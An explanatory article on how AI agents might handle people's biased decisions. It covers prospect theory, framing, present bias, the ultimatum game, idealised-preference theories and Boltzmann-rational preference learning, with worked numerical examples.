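# Aligning autonomous agents with people whose decisions are biased

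## Biased decisions and the agents that must deal with them

Aligning an AI system means getting it to act as people want, or at least in ways they would accept. One common approach is to learn what people want from their choices, but choices reflect this imperfectly. People turn down favourable bets because they dread losing, refuse money when they find the offer insulting, and reverse a decision when somebody rewords the question. Psychologists and economists have studied these tendencies for decades and found many of them regular enough to predict.

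When an AI agent trades, drives, bargains or books travel among people whose decisions are biased, its designers can have it copy the biases, correct for them, or predict them without sharing them. They can also have it follow agreed rules instead of preferences guessed from behaviour. All four options have defenders, and the disagreement between them depends on a few ideas from decision theory and psychology.

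### Agents, rewards and preferences

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy specifies which action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, the designer supplies a reward, a number the agent receives after each action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually giving later rewards less weight.

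The problem gets harder when several parties act at once. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) models this case as a game in which each agent has its own reward, which depends on everyone's actions. In a shared environment, the results of an agent's actions depend on what people do, and the results of people's actions depend on what the agent does. A car merging into traffic is in a shared environment, unlike a program that analyses a finished chess game.

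Unlike rewards, which come from designers, preferences belong to the people an agent deals with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as Ada preferring X to Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, with no mention of mental states, but economists have largely not followed him. If preferences and choices are different, an agent that watches Ada choose has evidence about her preferences but may still get them wrong.

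### Expected utility

Suppose a stranger offers Ada one toss of a fair coin. She wins 110 if it lands heads and loses 100 if it lands tails. On average, she gains 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = 5.

The usual standard of rationality for such choices is expected utility. A utility function u gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it, and the expected utility of a gamble is the sum, over its outcomes, of probability times utility:

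EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Under expected utility theory, a rational person takes the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Researchers commonly model AI systems as expected-utility agents, which choose in the same way.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions ranks gambles as if by the expected value of some utility function. The person can compare any two gambles (completeness). If she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C (transitivity). If she ranks a gamble between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good to her (continuity). Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change how she ranks them (independence). The Stanford Encyclopedia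 of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but notes that typical people do not conform to it and that some philosophers also reject it as a standard, partly because of how it handles aversion to risk.

Ada can refuse the bet and still maximize her expected utility. Her utility may rise more slowly as she gets richer, so that winning 110 would add less utility than losing 100 would take away. But if her utility is logarithmic, a common textbook assumption, she should refuse only if her total wealth is below 1,100. If she is well off and still refuses, her refusal needs another explanation, and whether it is an error is a separate question.

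Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no unified definition of a rational agent in AI research. In most environments, an agent cannot be perfectly rational, which would mean maximising expected utility with every action. Under Herbert Simon's alternative, bounded rationality, a person takes the first option that meets some level of aspiration. Bounded optimality means making the best decisions that the available computing resources allow. The same choice can therefore be rational under one of these definitions but not another.

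### Framing and present bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of rationality. Unlike random slips, which tend to cancel out over many decisions, a bias keeps producing errors in the same direction. In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) count roughly 200 biases that researchers have identified since the 1950s, with no accepted theory of where they come from. Framing, present bias and loss aversion matter most for what follows.

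The best-known demonstration of framing is a story problem from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. People choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 lives. One group of 152 people read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the sure option. Another 155 people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the sure option. The outcomes and odds are identical in both versions, so no utility function over lives can produce both majorities. University faculty and physicians showed the same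 reversal.

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Living Economics' *Doing It Now or Later* describes a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Asked in February, virtually everyone picks the seven hours, but when 1 April comes, most people put the work off until 15 April.

The standard formula, which the lecture notes *Present-Biased Preferences* (2024) trace to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997), multiplies the value of a result t periods away by βδᵗ and gives an immediate result full weight. δ represents ordinary patience, and β, a number below 1, further discounts every result that is not immediate. Suppose a person can do seven hours of work on 1 April or eight hours a fortnight later, with β = 0.8 and δ ignored over the fortnight. In February both dates lie in the future, so the costs are 0.8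 × 7 = 5.6 and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, and the person prefers the earlier date. On 1 April the seven hours count in full, so the costs are 7 and 6.4, and the person postpones the work.

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who do not foresee their future lapses, from sophisticated people, who do. Foresight reduces procrastination but makes people more likely to take an immediate reward too soon.

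### Prospect theory and Ada's refusal

Loss aversion is the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size. It is central to prospect theory, the model of risky choice that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1979 and revised in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). In the model, people value gains and losses from a reference point, often what they have now, rather than final wealth, and they distort probabilities.

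The value function, with the parameters that have since become standard, is

- for a gain x: v(x) = x^0.88
- for a loss of size x: v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 makes each further unit matter a little less, for gains and losses alike. The multiplier of 2.25, usually written λ, is the loss aversion. Probabilities then pass through a weighting function,

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

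with c = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Small chances count for more than they should and large ones for less. A 5 percent chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.13, and a 95 percent chance about 0.79. This fits what people in the 1992 experiment were willing to trade: the median participant valued a 5 percent chance of 100 dollars at 14 dollars, and a 95 percent chance at only 78. (With more than two outcomes, the 1992 version applies w to the chance of doing at least this well, or this badly, and takes differences.)

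For Ada's bet, the reference point is zero and both probabilities are one half. The weights are 0.4206 for the gain and 0.4540 for the loss.

- The gain: 0.4206 × 110^0.88 ≈ 26.3
- The loss: 0.4540 × (−2.25) × 100^0.88 ≈ −58.8

The total is about −32 in units of felt value, and walking away is worth zero, so Ada refuses. To her, the bet is as bad as a sure loss of about 21 in money, even though it would make her 5 richer on average.

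Tversky and Kahneman fitted these parameters to only 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat 25 dollars. The median student required a possible gain of 202 to accept an even chance of losing 100. The formula with the median parameters predicts a required gain of about 274, so it overstates the students' reluctance. Individual answers were also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.55 between the students' valuations of the same gambles in different sessions.

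The size of λ has held up reasonably well on average. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, which would put Ada's bet at about −25. But people vary widely. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, ran surveys with real payoffs on representative samples of the US population, 3,000 people in all, and found about half to be loss tolerant, meaning that they accept some bets that lose money on average. In one sample of 1,000, 60 percent accepted an even chance to win 10 or lose 12, a worse deal than Ada's, compared with 28 percent of Pittsburgh undergraduates. A panel of 87 economists had predicted the student figure almost exactly but guessed 30 percent for the general public.

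The gap with earlier work exists partly because most earlier participants were students. The questions may also contribute, since, as Chapman and colleagues point out, it is hard to identify people who would take a losing bet in a study that never offers one. With the other parameters held fixed, Ada's bet becomes acceptable once λ falls to about 1. She therefore represents a large group of people, but by no means everyone, and an agent that assumed λ = 2.25 for each new user would misjudge many of them.

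### Anger, regret and borrowed moods

An emotional bias is a systematic effect of a feeling on a choice. Psychologists distinguish integral feelings, which arise from the decision itself, from incidental feelings, which carry over from something else. Ada's fear of losing the 100 is integral, while a feeling left over from a quarrel that morning would be incidental.

Integral feelings can be good guides. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, describes patients with damage to a brain area that links emotion with thought. These patients keep choosing a risky option that they know is worse, some until they go bankrupt, apparently because they lack the ordinary fear. Anger motivates people to resist injustice, which is why someone may reject an insulting share of a sum of money even though they then get nothing. People also act on the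 regret they expect to feel. Ada pictures the coin landing tails, imagines wishing she had said no, and says no. The same kinds of feeling also mislead people. Someone afraid of flying may drive instead, although driving the same distance is much more likely to kill them.

Carried-over feelings are harder to defend, because they hold no information about the choice. In a 1983 experiment by Johnson and Tversky, people who had just read distressing newspaper stories gave higher estimates of deaths from many causes, including ones unrelated to the stories. The effect also depends on which unpleasant feeling a person has. Lerner and Keltner found that frightened people judge future events pessimistically, while angry people judge them optimistically. An angry Ada might therefore take a gamble that a frightened Ada would refuse, although a coin toss with known odds leaves less room for this than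 most real prospects do. An agent that logged either decision as her settled taste would mistake the effect of a mood left over from that morning for a lasting preference.

How the two kinds of feeling combine is mostly unknown. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) note that researchers have seldom studied them together.

### What should an agent do for Ada?

Suppose Ada has delegated her small financial decisions to a software agent, and the agent is offered the coin toss while nobody can reach her. She would refuse it.

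The agent could refuse the bet because Ada would. On this view, the agent's job is to represent Ada, including her dread of losses, and it fails to do that if it takes bets she would turn down.

The agent could accept the bet because it makes money on average. The argument is that Ada would want the bet herself if she were calm, well informed and free of the bias.

The agent could keep its own valuation of the bet, predict that the person will refuse it, and plan around her refusal. It might look for terms she would accept, such as a win of 300 against the same loss, or pass on this bet because she would close the account after one losing toss.

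The agent could instead follow a rule she has agreed to, such as asking her before any bet that could lose more than 50. If the rule covers the case, the agent doesn't need to decide whether her refusal is a bias or a preference.

### Beside people, against them, for them

How appealing each answer is depends on the agent's role. In the coin toss above, the agent acts for a person, as a delegate. Agents also act alongside people, on a road or in a joint task where both sides gain from coordinating, and against people, as rival traders or opposing negotiators.

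Predicting Ada's bias can help or hurt her, depending on whether the agent is her partner or her opponent. Suppose she and an agent are partners in a venture with the same odds and payoffs as her bet, and it goes ahead only if both sign. An agent that takes her for an expected-value maximiser will prepare for a venture she won't sign, so predicting her bias helps them both. Now suppose Ada is already stuck with the bet and the agent is a trader on the other side. By the prospect-theory formula, she would pay up to about 21 to be rid of something worth +5 on average, so a trader that knew this could take both her money and the bet.

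An agent can also serve one biased person while dealing with another. An agent that negotiates a lease, for example, acts for the tenant and against the landlord, who has biases too. Waldner and colleagues separate these roles in their simulations. The AI competitor maximises expected reward, while an agent that represents a human learns with prospect-theory preferences. This modelling choice favours the view that a delegate should value things as its principal does.

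Gulati and colleagues classify these encounters differently, by whether the system is something a person meets in the world, assists their thinking, or observes it. This is useful for designing interfaces, but it leaves out whose interests the agent serves, and most of the dispute over biases depends on that.

### Why nobody can simply write the preferences down

Several obstacles make it hard for Ada to list her preferences in advance and for the agent to work from that list, though this would save trouble.

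Ada's preferences have gaps, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes three kinds. She may have a ranking that she could find with some reflection. She may have no ranking yet and could settle on more than one. Or she may be unable to compare the options on one scale, such as the extinction of the giant panda and the destruction of the pyramids at Giza. Asking her more questions fills the first kind of gap. With the second kind, the questions themselves may determine her answer, and with the third there is no answer to find.

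The preferences Ada does have may be inconsistent. Someone offered a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but clearly prefer the first to the last. A reward function can't represent this pattern because it places every option on a single numerical scale. Ada's preferences also depend on her purpose, so she might want wood to heat a room but bricks to build one.

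Ada's biases would also affect her answers. She would write one list in February and a different one on 1 April. The form has to describe the outcomes of the disease programmes somehow, and she would rank the programmes one way if it mentioned lives saved and the other way if it mentioned deaths.

Choices that each look reasonable can produce a bad result when an agent combines them. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, first between a sure gain of 240 dollars and a 25 percent chance of gaining 1,000, and then between a sure loss of 750 and a 75 percent chance of losing 1,000. The most common pair, chosen by 73 percent, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25 percent chance to win 240 dollars and a 75 percent chance to lose 760. The opposite pair, chosen by only 3 percent, gives a 25 percent chance to win 250 and a 75 percent chance to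 lose 750, which is 10 dollars better in either outcome. When another 86 people saw the combined versions, all of them chose the better pair. An agent that carried out the majority's two original choices would give its owner the combination that everyone in the second group rejected.

Designers therefore often have agents infer preferences from behaviour. This requires a human model, which is a set of assumptions or a trained predictor that links what people want to what they do. A widely used one is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones. It allows for random mistakes, but Ada's refusal isn't random, since she would make the same choice again tomorrow.

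## The view that agents should decide as people do

On this view, an agent that acts for people or works beside them should share their tendencies, including some that violate expected utility theory. Ada refuses the coin toss consistently enough for a designer to copy her refusal, so the designer should do so. Few researchers would extend this to every bias. Gulati and colleagues call for AI systems that model, understand and "possibly replicate" human biases. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi favour building in some human heuristics, but leave open whether AI should correct human irrationality or adapt to it. It makes sense to judge the case one tendency at a time, because the arguments for human-like agents support different conclusions.

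### Agents that people can anticipate

People often predict one another by asking what they would do in the other's place. If Ada would turn down a risky venture, she can guess that a human partner would too. If her partner is an agent that accepts every bet with a positive average payoff, her guess will be wrong, and she may pull out of a partnership that was making her money.

Research that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi review suggests that users judge a smart system irrational when its actions differ from what they expected, and that people lose trust in an algorithm much sooner than in a person.

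There is less evidence that human-like decisions would earn trust. Experiments on human-like machines have mostly given them human physical features, which raised trust and satisfaction. The effect of human-like reasoning is not well understood, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi warn that people can see a less rational agent as incompetent. An agent can also be predictable without deciding as people do. For example, Ada could easily predict the choices of an agent that refuses every bet that could lose more than 50.

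### Conventions that reward cannot choose

Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor. If both keep to their right, or both to their left, they pass, and each scores 1. Otherwise they bump into each other, and each scores 0. Keeping right and keeping left are both conventions, ways to coordinate that work only if others follow them too.

A designer might train an agent for this corridor by self-play, in which it interacts with copies of itself. The copies will settle on one side, but nothing in the reward favours the side that people use. If 90 percent of the people in the building keep right, an agent that learned to keep left scores 1 in every training encounter but 0.1 on average in the building. More self-play won't help, since the agent's training score is already perfect.

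An agent that coordinates with people has to learn what they do. One method is human-regularised training, which rewards results but penalises departures from a policy that imitates people. The need to coordinate is a strong argument for using human data but a weaker one for copying biases, because following a convention such as keeping to the right isn't an error. An agent could also learn which side people keep to and simply choose the best response. The argument applies to biases mainly where a convention depends on people's feelings, as it does when they divide money.

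### Shortcuts for limited time and information

Some biases come from rules of thumb that work well when time or information is short. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi borrow the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's example of a robot that has to catch a ball. The robot could measure the ball's speed and angle and compute the possible trajectories. Or, like professional athletes, it could watch the ball while running and adjust to the angle of its gaze. The second method needs only the angle of gaze and catches the ball about as well.

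For some sets of weights, a shortcut of this kind provably makes the same choices as a full calculation. Suppose an agent compares two flights on three yes-or-no features, with weights of 4 for a direct route, 2 for a refundable ticket and 1 for an aisle seat. A full calculation adds up each flight's weights. The take-the-best heuristic checks the features from the highest weight to the lowest, stops at the first one where the flights differ, and picks the flight that has it. The two methods always agree because each weight exceeds the sum of those below it (4 > 2 + 1 and 2 > 1). With weights of 4, 3 and 2 they could disagree, since a refundable ticket and an aisle seat together would outweigh a direct route.

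Shortcuts can even beat more thorough methods when data are scarce. Gulati and colleagues cite a spam filter by Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa that uses two human biases, both of them logical errors. Symmetry bias is inferring "mail with this word is spam" from "spam contains this word". Mutual exclusion bias is inferring "mail that isn't spam lacks this word" from the same premise. On a small, unbalanced dataset, the filter outperformed the leading alternatives of its time.

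None of these examples involves loss aversion or framing, however. Human shortcuts also suit human limits, and software that can check a million flights in a second may need different shortcuts. It may also learn useful ones on its own. Chen and colleagues, in work that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite, trained an agent only to maximise its total reward, and it learned to compare options with one another, which many theorists regard as irrational. In very noisy settings, adding such comparisons to calculation worked better than calculation alone. If agents learn good shortcuts through ordinary training, designers have less reason to copy them from people.

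### The ultimatum game

A different defence of emotional tendencies is that they can work as commitments. The usual test case is the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze first studied experimentally in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

In the ultimatum game, a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer the minimum. People behave differently. *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game* reports that proposers typically offer 40 to 50 percent of the total and that responders tend to reject offers below 30 percent. Heffner and FeldmanHall (2022) report in *A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions* that responders reject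 offers below 20 percent about half the time.

The acceptance rates below are illustrative, but they roughly fit these findings. The sum to split is 100.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.9 |
| 10 | 25% | 22.5 |
| 20 | 50% | 40 |
| 30 | 70% | 49 |
| 40 | 90% | 54 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 |

A proposer who expects the responder to be purely self-interested offers 1 and expects to keep 99, but earns less than 10 on average. The best offer in the table is 40.

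### Refusal as a commitment

Suppose at first that Ada, now the responder, cares only about money. She can announce that she will reject anything below 40, but the proposer has no reason to believe her. If the proposer offers 20, rejecting it costs her 20 and gains her nothing.

In 1988 the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can solve this problem. Someone who gets angry at an insulting offer really will reject it, because at that moment she would rather have nothing than take it. If other people can see this in her face or know it from her reputation, they will offer her more to begin with.

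A simple formula makes the effect visible. Suppose that accepting an offer x below 50 gives Ada the money but also hurts her by a times the shortfall from an equal split. Accepting is then worth

x − a(50 − x)

and rejecting is worth zero, so she accepts only offers above 50a/(1 + a). If a = 0, she accepts anything, and a proposer who knows this offers her 1. If a = 4, her threshold is 40, and the same proposer offers 41. Ada ends up 40 richer because of a feeling that, if she ever had to act on it, would cost her money.

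That result depends on proposers knowing about her threshold. Suppose a fraction q of them can tell what she will accept, while the rest offer everyone 20. With a threshold of 40, Ada averages 41q, since she rejects every offer of 20. With no threshold, she averages q + 20(1 − q). Her anger therefore leaves her better off only if q is above one third.

### Whether anger causes the refusals

Frank's account predicts that angry people will reject insulting offers even when it achieves nothing. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing the ultimatum game with the impunity game, in which a responder can refuse her share but the proposer keeps his anyway. Proposers chose between a 50:50 and an 80:20 split without knowing which game they were in, so responders had no reason to expect better offers in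 one than in the other. Pairings were anonymous and changed every round, and proposers learned only their total at the end, so nobody could build a reputation for toughness.

Responders rejected 33.3 percent of the 80:20 offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 percent in the impunity game, even though they reported more anger in the impunity game. Their frowns, measured with electrodes on the face, did not predict rejection either. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people reject unfair offers because they want to punish the proposer or even out the result, and that they mostly stop when rejection can do neither.

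Other evidence also suggests that anger plays a smaller part in rejections than the usual explanation holds. Heffner and FeldmanHall had 715 people mark how they felt about each offer on a grid running from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to intense. A neural network then estimated which of 20 emotions each mark most resembled. Sadness, disappointment and disgust fitted rejections better than anger, which came fifth and led only for the lowest offers, 5 percent of the total. These rankings are rough, because the network picked the right emotion only 36 percent of the time in testing, against 5 percent by chance. Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (2010) found in *I'm Worth More than That* that people with a positive disposition rejected more unfair offers, and suggest that a sense of self-worth may explain this.

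The matter is not settled. Some earlier experiments found similar rejection rates in the impunity and ultimatum games, and *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* reports evidence from anonymous games that feelings alone can lead people to reject unfair offers.

In the commitment argument, a proposer offers more because the responder is firmly prepared to reject an unfair offer at a cost to herself. A taste for punishing unfairness would work as well as anger, but either would have to make rejection likely enough. At the rejection rate in the experiment by Buskens and colleagues, a proposer who knew the game was an ultimatum game would still average about 53 from an 80:20 offer, against 50 from an equal split that everyone accepts. Fair offers would pay better only if responders rejected more than 37.5 percent of the unfair ones.

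### Predicting a refusal and being ready to refuse

The main objection to human-like agents is that an agent can exploit or accommodate anger without having any. This is correct for a proposer. Given the acceptance rates in the table, it will offer 40 and earn 54 on average, whatever its internal workings. An agent that copied human proposers might even earn less, since people often offer half.

The objection fails when the agent is the responder in an ultimatum game. Even if the agent predicts every human proposer perfectly, people will offer it very little once they learn that it accepts any positive amount. Its predictions can't help, because the proposer moves first and bases the offer on what the agent will accept. To get better offers, the agent must actually be willing to reject low ones.

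*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI proposers with AI responders in a mathematical model. The model has 100 simulated human proposers, who offer either 50 or 10 out of 100, and 100 simulated human responders, who accept either both offers or only 50. The simulated people tend to copy whoever in their role earns more. When earnings had little influence on whom they copied, adding one AI responder that accepted only 50 was enough to make fairness the norm in both groups. When they almost always copied higher earners, about 58 such responders were needed, and AI proposers that always offered 50 had no effect.

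When an AI responder rejects low offers, it makes them less profitable, so human proposers learn to stop making them. But an AI proposer that is generous to everyone pays lenient and strict responders the same amount, so human responders don't learn to reject low offers.

Song and colleagues also tried AI proposers that know each responder's threshold and offer 50 only to those who insist on it. These did better than either of the other types because, in sufficient numbers, they make it more profitable to be strict. If all 100 human proposers offer 10 and M of these AI proposers join them, a strict responder averages 50M/(100 + M) and a lenient one averages 10, so the strict responder earns more once M exceeds 25. An agent that only predicts can thus spread fairness as a proposer, but only by rewarding responders who are ready to refuse low offers. The model assumes that these agents know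 every threshold in advance, and no people took part, so the results are weak evidence about real markets.

Even for responders, the argument doesn't require giving the agent a temper like Ada's. A designer could give it a fixed threshold of 40 and publish the code, which a proposer could check more reliably than a facial expression. The threshold would serve the same purpose as the emotion does in people, and could avoid the moods and misreadings that come with it.

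People seem willing to let machines reject offers for them. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found no sign that people consider it less appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for the person to reject it themselves. But people may treat offers from machines differently. According to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*, responders reject far fewer unfair offers when they believe the proposer is a computer. An agent trained on offers between people could therefore be more generous than it needs to be, although responders might reject more unfair offers if they knew the computer was bargaining for a person.

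### Building human tendencies in on purpose

Agents that run on language models already have some of these tendencies, because the models learn from human text. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that several studies found language models reject low offers much as people do, unless the models are instructed to be purely rational maximisers. How closely they match people varies with the model and the prompt. In a simulation in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), language-model proposers offered an average of 41 out of 100, and low offers were rejected much more often.

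An agent that learns from people's choices can also learn behaviour that people adopt because they know they are training it. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five studies with the ultimatum game and told some participants that their answers would train an AI. These participants changed their choices to teach it to make fair proposals, so an agent that copied them would reflect how they wanted an AI to behave more than how they usually play.

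Gulati and colleagues want designers to work with biases deliberately, partly by copying them and partly by correcting them. Their BIASeD proposal selects 20 biases and sets out three lines of research: whether people show the same biases towards machines as towards each other, whether biases can improve algorithms, and how to model biases computationally. Much of the proposal consists of open questions, such as whether people, who tend to prefer the status quo, would trust a system more if it recommended fewer changes. Many of the suggested uses would counteract a bias, for example by showing varied evidence to someone who reads only what confirms their beliefs.

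*CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) offers a practical way to set how biased an agent is. Researchers who simulate societies with language models usually describe each character in words and hope that suitable behaviour follows. Liu and colleagues tested this approach with two characters, a pharmacy shopkeeper and an economics professor, because earlier research suggests that economists are less prone to framing. Of four models, only GPT-4o Mini behaved as expected. With DeepSeek-v3, the economist was more susceptible than the shopkeeper.

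CoBRA replaces the description with a number. It tests the agent on versions of eight classic experiments, two each for framing, confirmation bias, deference to authority and following the crowd. Each question has five possible answers, scored from 4 for the most biased to 0 for the least. If the agent chooses them, in that order, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, its score is 4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.05 = 2.95. The bias index is the average score over many versions of the question.

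The user asks for a level, such as 2.6, and the toolkit adjusts the agent until its measured score matches. It can do this in three ways:

- It can tell the model in the prompt to act with a given percentage of the bias.
- It can change the model's internal activity. The toolkit compares this activity when the prompt asks for the bias, asks for its absence or says nothing about it. It extracts the main direction of difference and adds a multiple of that direction while the model runs.
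- It can alter the model's weights, by training one copy on biased answers and another on unbiased ones and adding a multiple of the difference between them.

All three made different models behave more alike than ordinary prompting did. Prompts gave the widest range of bias but changed it in uneven jumps, while changes to internal activity shifted it more smoothly. Settings that Liu and colleagues calibrated on a question about insurance also worked on the disease problem, where higher settings produced more bias (a rank correlation above 0.96 across ten characters). Control was much less reliable on a logic puzzle that tests for confirmation bias. In a more open-ended task, agents read up to 15 gloomy social media posts and then wrote their own, and those set to follow the crowd more wrote gloomier posts.

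CoBRA's framing index measures a tendency related to the one Tversky and Kahneman studied, but not quite the same. One of its questions asks whether the model prefers a programme that saves 200 of 600 people or one in which 400 die. These outcomes are identical, and Tversky and Kahneman never asked people to choose between them.

CoBRA is also a tool for simulating people, and its results don't show that anyone would be better off dealing with the agents it produces. To give an agent Ada's dread of losses, a designer would first have to add a test for loss aversion, which is not among the four biases. The designer would then need answers from Ada, or from people like her, to know what level to set.

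## The view that agents should serve what people would want without their errors

If Ada thinks her dread of losses costs her money, she might prefer an agent that pursues her goals without sharing that dread. On this view, an agent should act on a person's idealised preferences, which are what she would want if she were informed, reflective and free of error.

### Idealised preferences

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes a person's actual preferences from her informed preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. Medicine A is the best treatment and B would do almost nothing, so Ron's informed preference is for A, and Harsanyi calls his actual preference mistaken. In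 earlier work Harsanyi wrote of true preferences, which also require careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice, a requirement that excludes many choices people make in a rage or a panic.

The philosopher Peter Railton illustrates the idea with an imaginary adviser in *Moral Realism* (1986). A traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is the same man with full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. What is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, which here is clear fluids. Railton doesn't use what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because the two have different needs. For example, only Lonnie needs more information.

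An adviser of this kind wouldn't necessarily tell Ada to take every bet with a positive average payoff. Just as Lonnie-Plus considers how much Lonnie would dislike the clear fluids, Ada-Plus would consider how much losing 100 would hurt Ada. Ada-Plus might tell her to refuse if the loss would upset her for weeks, but would probably tell her to accept if she would forget it by the next morning.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies the idea to AI systems far more capable than people. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky proposes that such an AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wish they were and had developed further together. The AI would act where those wishes agree.

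Yudkowsky also considers how far an extrapolation moves from the actual person. Fred would readily agree that he wants box B if somebody explained where the diamond was, so the distance is short. At a long distance, the present Fred couldn't understand what his idealised self wants. Yudkowsky argues that in everyday life, someone helping a friend should extrapolate only as far as the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too inclined to run other people's lives. He thinks different precautions apply to a powerful AI.

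The main argument for idealising is that people regret many of their own biased choices. The person who puts off seven hours of work on 1 April has to do eight hours a fortnight later. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An agent that kept supplying this person with cigarettes would serve them badly, even if it predicted their behaviour well. Regret is an imperfect test, because Ada would also regret accepting the bet if the coin landed tails, even if accepting had been sensible. Regret about how she decided, given what she knew at the time, is better evidence of a mistake.

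Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that an idealised self has authority over the real one. Suppose David is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. A fully informed David might love music and want his real self to go. But if the real David feels nothing for music, it is unclear why going would be good for him. An adviser could rely only on what David already likes, but would then fail people who would love music if they heard it. Zhuang is objecting to Railton's theory of value, but an agent that extrapolates from Ada's present wishes must also choose between what she already likes and what a fully informed Ada would want for her.

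### Working back from choices

No agent can interview Ada-Plus, so it has to infer what she would want from what Ada does. The usual starting point is the Boltzmann-rational model. For a choice between options A and B, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A) = e^(βr(A)) / (e^(βr(A)) + e^(βr(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the values of the options to the person, and β measures how consistently she picks the better one. (This β is unrelated to the one in the formula for present bias.) If A is the better option, the model gives these chances of choosing it:

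| β | A better by 0.5 | A better by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% |
| 5 | 92% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large she almost never makes a mistake. Mistakes are most common when the options are nearly equal. Jeon, Milli and Dragan justify the formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) on the grounds that, if a designer knows only how well a person does on average, it adds no further assumptions about how she chooses.

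To learn preferences, an agent uses the formula in reverse to find values that make the observed choices likely. Suppose Ada picks tea over coffee 73 times out of 100. If β = 1, tea must be worth about 1 more to her than coffee, but a difference of 0.5 explains her choices equally well if β = 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β therefore requires a calibration reward, meaning a task in which the designer already knows what the person is trying to achieve and can count how often the person gets it wrong.

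Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, uses the same formula. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns scores that fit their choices, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. Developers often leave β at 1.

The choice of β matters most when people make many mistakes. Suppose Ada picks an option that is worse for her by 1 unit. With β = 1, the agent assigns this choice a probability of 27 percent, so it barely updates its estimate of her preferences. With β = 5, it assigns a probability of 0.7 percent, so a single slip makes it nearly certain that she prefers the worse option. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found the same asymmetry in simulations and advises designers who are unsure of β to guess low.

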